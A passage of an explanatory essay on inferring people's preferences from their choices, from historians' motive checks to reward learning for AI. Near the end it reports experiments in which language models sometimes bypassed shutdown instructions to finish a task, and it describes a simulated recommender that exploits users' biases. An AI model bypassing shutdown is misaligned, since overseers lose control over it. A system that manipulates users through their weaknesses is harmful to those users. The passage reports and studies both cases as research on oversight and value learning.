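In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis added that we should interpret Karl by whatever scheme works best for people in general. A faulty calculator can still have a number in its memory, because the same physical state stores that number in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, Karl might want fame even if his behaviour alone would fit some other desire better. This method uses evidence that no single person's policy contains, but it assumes we know which other people are enough like Karl.

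### How historians establish motives

Elster faces the problem in practice. If we say that a man changed his religion because he wanted power, and our only evidence is that he changed his religion, our argument is circular. Elster rejects the assumption that people want whatever serves their interests, and the assumption that they want whatever their actions bring about, though he thinks both can suggest hypotheses. We have to look for other evidence, which may mislead us because people have reasons to lie about their motives. In the French wars of religion, each side accused the other of using religion as a pretext.

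One check is to compare what people said in public with what they said when they had less reason to pretend. In 1789, some members of the French constituent assembly voted against a second chamber and a royal veto, and told the assembly they were acting in the public interest. In letters to their wives, they said they feared being killed if they voted the other way.

Another check is whether people act on the motives they claim. In 1996, kidnappers in Costa Rica demanded $1 million, lower food prices, a higher minimum wage and the release of prisoners. They settled for $200,000 and dropped the political demands, which persuaded the authorities that they had only wanted money.

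These checks can fail. French aristocrats who fled to London during the Revolution rented rooms by the week to show that they expected to go home soon, but those who had secretly given up hope would have done the same. Elster suggests combining several checks. A false motive has to fit everything else a person says and does, and one slip can expose it, so few people can keep up a pretence for long.

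Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies here, because letters and ransom negotiations are also behaviour. The kidnappers might have cared only about food prices and been hopeless at bargaining. But Elster is choosing among a few familiar motives, such as religion, power and money, rather than all possible reward functions. He also relies on knowing that people usually lie for a reason and find it hard to lie consistently. Given that knowledge, the letters are good evidence. He is less confident that there is always a preference to find. He takes the keyboard experiment to suggest that some people had no real preference about the price until somebody asked.

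### Weaker assumptions about the planner

Researchers who build machines to infer preferences now mostly accept that the machines need an assumption, and look for a better one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates Armstrong and Mindermann's result and concludes that any method that uses behaviour alone must assume a lot about how rewards produce that behaviour. One alternative is to learn the connection from examples, but this requires somebody to know the rewards in those examples already.

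In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the person chooses well from the start. They study whether an observer can infer the reward function of someone who is still learning how to get what she wants. In one version, they assume only that her average regret per decision shrinks towards zero. In another, they assume that her choices gradually approach the softmax rule. They prove that some inference methods have guarantees in these settings, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

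Suppose a woman tries both coffee and tea at a new café and after a month nearly always orders tea. An observer who assumed she had chosen well all along would have to explain the early coffees, perhaps by saying that her tastes had changed. An observer who assumes she was learning can treat them as experiments and conclude that she prefers tea. That conclusion still depends on an assumption about how she turns preferences into choices, because a woman who was getting better at choosing the drink she hated would have ordered the same drinks. But the assumption that people tend to improve with practice is much more plausible than the assumption that they make no systematic mistakes on their first day.

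## AI systems trained on human choices: what a wrong model of the chooser does

Like an economist, an AI system that learns what people want from their choices needs a model of how they choose. Its designers usually pick the softmax rule. If people choose in some other way, the system may learn the wrong preferences however much data it has.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

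A system that learns from demonstrations looks for the reward function under which a softmax chooser would have been most likely to do what the person did. This is much like estimating Zurcher's costs from his decisions about when to replace bus engines.

Some tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. Someone who can't write a good sonnet may still be able to tell which of two sonnets is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe how developers use such judgements to train language models. The language model writes two answers, and a person picks one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, and use its scores to train the language model further. If the reward model gives the answers scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual formula for the chance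 that the person picks the first is

$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

This is the softmax rule for two options, with β set to 1, so an answer that scores one unit higher than the other again has a 73% chance of being picked.

The formula treats everything that affects a choice other than the reward as random error. Suppose tired annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. The reward model will learn that the extra length is worth one unit of reward. A million more comparisons by tired annotators would only confirm this estimate, and the language model would learn to write longer answers.

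### The café and the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of a woman who sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose, in a version of this example, that a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the café 10. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything *d* minutes away by 1 + *d*. The café is 7 minutes from her home and the doughnut shop is 5, and the two routes are the same for the first 4 minutes. The shop has another branch 4 minutes from her home in the opposite direction.

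| Where she is | Café | Doughnut shop on the way | Other branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| After 4 minutes | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

A walker prefers the café when she is at home, so she sets out for it. Four minutes later the doughnut is only a minute away, and she prefers that instead. Evans and colleagues call such a walker naive because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind.

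An observer who assumes random error sees a woman eating a doughnut and concludes that she probably prefers doughnuts. But then she should have gone to the nearer branch, so this observer has to treat her route as an error. An observer who allows for temptation can explain both the route and the doughnut. If this observer also knows how she discounts and that a doughnut is worth 6 to her, the café must be worth more than 9.6, or she would have gone to the nearer branch, and less than 12, or she would have walked on to the café. A navigation app built on the first observer's model would direct her to doughnut shops, while one built on the second's might offer a route that avoids them.

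Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers both temptation and random error as explanations for a person's choices. They gave it three walks by the same person. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and on the other she took a longer route to a café, as someone might if she knew she would be tempted. The program calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could account for the café trip only as random error.

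When the researchers showed the same outings to 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. So the program was close to human judgement, but the people were almost evenly divided. The walker was imaginary, so nobody could check who was right.

False beliefs can explain the same behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers added that a noodle shop on the longer route was closed. Some people then suggested that the walker had been heading there without knowing it was closed, and had settled for the café. Both the people and the program ranked false beliefs as a more plausible explanation than an effort to avoid temptation.

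A system that assumes the wrong bias can do as much harm as one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student was too optimistic about how long the work would take, but a system that attributed the behaviour to temptation might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

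### Judging results or judging decisions

Comparisons raise a further problem, because the designer has to assume what people are comparing. When people watch two short clips of a car or a robot, most researchers have assumed that they tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. If actions have predictable results, then

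$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\big[\text{reward during the clip}+V(\text{end})\big]$$

where *V* is the most that anyone could still achieve from that point on.

In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before it crashes. In the other clip, a car that was about to crash gets away with a scrape. If a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100, the figures are:

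| Clip | Reward during the clip | *V* at the start | *V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escaping with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who compared total rewards would pick the first clip more than 99% of the time, while someone who compared decisions would almost always pick the second, as most people presumably would. A system that assumed people were comparing totals would then have to conclude that scraping a wall is good.

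Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of clips from a simple grid-based game. Regret predicted these comparisons better than total reward did, and rewards learned with the regret model led to behaviour that suited people better. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while comparisons based on total reward sometimes don't, for example when people never make random slips.

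The regret model assumes people recognise a good decision when they see one, which is less plausible in fields they know little about. It also assumes they judge the decision rather than its result, so they would not prefer a clip of someone buying a lottery ticket just because the ticket won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either results or decisions, depending on their training and how the question is asked. If so, designers can influence whether their data reflect judgements of results or of decisions, and should match the model to the question they asked.

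The two models agree when both clips start from the same situation, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. The choice between the models therefore matters more when people compare parts of a long task, such as the first ten minutes of an AI agent's work on software.

### Which errors are harmless

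Skalse and Abate worked out mathematically how wrong a behavioural model can be before the rewards inferred with it are wrong. They treat the difference between two reward functions as harmless if both rank all policies in the same order. For example, it is harmless to double every reward, or to move reward between the present and the future in a way that cancels out, as in the two explanations of Zurcher's replacements. A looser standard requires only that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies.

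The assumption that people always take the best action tolerates no errors by either standard. The softmax rule does much better by the looser standard. It still leads to the right optimal policies if every action has some chance of being chosen and the best actions are always the most likely, whatever pattern people's errors otherwise follow. The walker doesn't meet this condition, because at the corner she is most likely to turn towards the doughnuts, although the café is worth more to her.

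The softmax rule can have the wrong value of β and still rank all the policies correctly, but any other error in the rule can make the ranking wrong. The ranking matters when a system can't carry out the best policy, perhaps because the café is closed, and has to choose among the others.

A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose a woman can do a task now to receive something worth 1,000 next month. Doing the task is worth −905 to her and her monthly discount factor is 0.90, so the deal is worth −905 + 900 = −5. An observer knows about the 1,000 and can work out the −5 from how often she turns such deals down, but assumes a discount factor of 0.89. The observer will infer that the task is worth −895 to her, because −895 + 890 is also −5. A system that used these two figures would still correctly turn down this deal, since the two errors cancel. But if someone offered her 900 today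 to do the same task, the system would accept for her, expecting a gain of 5, and she would lose 5.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two rank all policies the same way. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward function will differ from the true one by less than 0.5, which they consider very large. The result holds for all the standard behavioural models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

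The same is true if the observer is wrong about the environment's dynamics, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each result. An action that gains 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 99 units 1% of the time is worth nothing on average. If the loss happens 2% of the time instead, the action is worth −1 on average. So a small error in a probability can change whether an action seems good or bad.

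These worst-case results show that some reward functions would mislead the observer, not that people are likely to have them. The scale also ignores the strength of preferences, so reversing a weak one can count as much as reversing a strong one. Both proofs fail for certain restricted sets of rewards. The proof about dynamics relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome, not just on the action and the situation. An observer could rule out such rewards in advance, but this would help only if the person's real reward function belonged to the restricted set.

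Hyperbolic discounting causes trouble even when the behavioural model is correct. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. Someone who divides values by 1 + *t* at *t* steps away works out at home that joining and exercising is worth

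$$-1-\tfrac{16}{2}+\tfrac{30}{3}=1$$

so she joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Exponential discounting, in which each further step reduces a value by the same proportion, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

Skalse and Abate prove that if people discount in any other way, their behaviour generally does not identify the policy that is best for them. For example, two people might both foresee their lapses and follow the softmax rule with β at 1. One has the costs and benefits above. For the other, membership costs 0.33, exercising costs 1 and there are no benefits. Each has a 39% chance of joining and, after joining, a 27% chance of exercising. But judged from home, the best policy is to join and exercise for the first person and to stay at home for the second. We couldn't tell from even unlimited records of their visits which of them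 would welcome encouragement to exercise.

### Learning the biases from data

A system could try to learn the chooser's bias instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 on simulated people, whose rewards the researchers knew. Each simulated person moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly. The others were a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one who looked only a few steps ahead, one overconfident about where each move would lead, and one underconfident about it. The researchers also made a version of each that chose by the softmax rule, for a total of 12.

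A neural network learned to imitate how each demonstrator turned rewards into actions. In one version, it trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards before the system inferred the rewards for 1,000 others. In a second version, it knew no rewards but started from the assumption that the demonstrator was close to perfect. The researchers then used the inferred rewards to plan, and measured how much of the maximum true reward they obtained:

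| Method | Average over all 12 | Perfect planner | Perfect planner with softmax noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assuming perfect choice | 67% | 87% | 9% |
| Network assuming the softmax rule | 80% | 74% | 91% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| Network that started near perfection | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Exact calculation assuming perfect choice | 72% | 98% | 9% |

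On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model. But the networks only approximated planning, and when the demonstrator was perfect, they did about 10 percentage points worse than the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much bigger than the benefit of learning biases. Their averages favour learning more than that conclusion suggests, because the exact calculation failed badly for four of the six demonstrators with softmax noise. The exact calculation's 98% shows how well a system can do if its designers already know how people choose.

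The second version of the network obtained only 3% when it did not start with a model of a near-perfect chooser. Without that start, it had no information about whether demonstrators were seeking rewards or avoiding them, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

In 2021, Chan, Critch and Dragan tested many models of bias from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, they found that a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. Improving a model can therefore be worthwhile, even though the worst-case theorems show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee an accurate inferred reward.

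### Google Maps and what its success shows

Google Maps is the best case for learning rewards from behaviour. In work published in 2024, Google researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust describe it as the largest real-world application they know of. The model had 360 million parameters, and the researchers reported routes that were 16–24% better.

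Few drivers could say how many minutes they would give up to avoid a steep hill, and no engineer could write a formula that suited everyone, so even a misspecified model may be much better than a guess. Navigation also suits learning from people's choices unusually well. The map shows where each turn leads, which removes most of the uncertainty about dynamics. People repeat many of their trips, and the system both learns from routes and recommends them.

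If we judge a route-recommendation system by how often it matches people's choices, its score can improve without the system learning what they value. Suppose commuters take the motorway because they overestimate the delays on a back road. A system that learns to recommend the motorway will match their choices more often but save them no time.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted a demonstrator's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, the most accurate method was the network that had obtained only 3% of the reward. It predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the same network when it started out close to perfect planning. So accurate prediction, even in new surroundings, is weak evidence that a system has the right reward.

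Gorman and Armstrong simulated a website that recommends one of 1,000 videos to each user every day. Users are more likely to finish a video if it suits their preferences, and also if it uses tricks that work on them, such as cliffhangers. A system that knew everything about its users and tried to get them to finish videos succeeded 77% of the time, while one that chose the video they would most enjoy succeeded 46% of the time. But on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, users averaged about −2.4 with the first system and +3 with the second. The researchers made up the formulas that produced these figures. In this simulation, anyone who compared the two systems by videos finished would pick the one that made users worse off.

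The first system's goal was to get users to finish videos, and its correct understanding of their biases helped it exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong therefore argue that it is safer for systems to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and work out their values from those. This is good advice where it can be followed, but a system that can learn only from behaviour needs some account of people's biases to work out their values.

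### Varied evidence and questions

One remedy is to combine kinds of evidence that go wrong in different ways. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help, since tired annotators would favour long answers in every batch of comparisons. In the walker's case, we could see what she orders if she has to choose lunch the day before, when neither the café nor the doughnut shop is close. If she usually picks the café then but buys doughnuts when she reaches the shop, temptation becomes a much better explanation than random error, though someone still has to decide which choice to respect.

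The system could also ask her whether she wants to avoid the doughnut shop. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues study, a person has no reason to lie to a machine whose only aim is to satisfy her preferences. She may still be wrong about herself, or give the answer she thinks she ought to give. But her answer at home and her behaviour at the shop door are unlikely to be distorted in the same way, so if they agree, that is some evidence of what she wants. Questions take up her time, so the system should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

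### Staying uncertain

A machine that knows it may be wrong about people's preferences has a reason to let them overrule it. Suppose that a machine is considering an action that would be worth either 10 or −10 to its user. It can act at once, or propose the action and let her decide, in which case a refusal is worth 0. The expected values are:

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs 20% of the time |
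|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

If the user never makes mistakes, the machine does better to ask her, whether or not it is unsure what she wants. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it should ask when it is unsure and act when it is confident. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this for two models of bounded people. A machine will always leave decisions to a fully rational person, but it will keep leaving them to a bounded one only if it tracks its uncertainty about what she wants. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, with no indication of how far off that score might be.

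Misspecification can defeat this remedy, because it can make a system confident in a wrong conclusion. After a million comparisons by tired annotators, a system that assumed the softmax rule would be nearly certain that people like long answers, so it would not ask them. The system has to be uncertain about the behavioural model too, as Evans and colleagues' program was when it compared temptation and noise as explanations for people's choices.

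The argument also depends on the machine having no goals other than its user's, which developers can't take for granted. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes bypassed a shutdown instruction to finish a task. They propose giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh them.

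### When people cannot compare the options

Benavoli and colleagues also object that annotators usually have to pick one of two answers, even if they can't say which is better. One answer may be more accurate and the other kinder. An annotator who has to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues show that the machine will then model her as irrational, although she has made no mistake.

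Under the softmax rule, an even split between the answers implies equal rewards. Suppose that developers then make the accurate answer clearer, an improvement that the annotator would value at one unit if she compared the old and new versions. The rule predicts that she will pick the accurate answer 73% of the time. But if accuracy and kindness are still incomparable to her, like the two cars that a five-cent discount couldn't separate, she may still pick it half the time. The system would then estimate the value of the extra clarity as zero.

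Developers could let annotators say that they can't compare two answers, and train the system to keep several possible rankings of those answers. The system would then sometimes have no single best answer, and would have to ask the user whether she prefers, for example, accuracy or kindness. Developers would also need to model why annotators choose this option, since a tired annotator might choose it to avoid reading two long answers.
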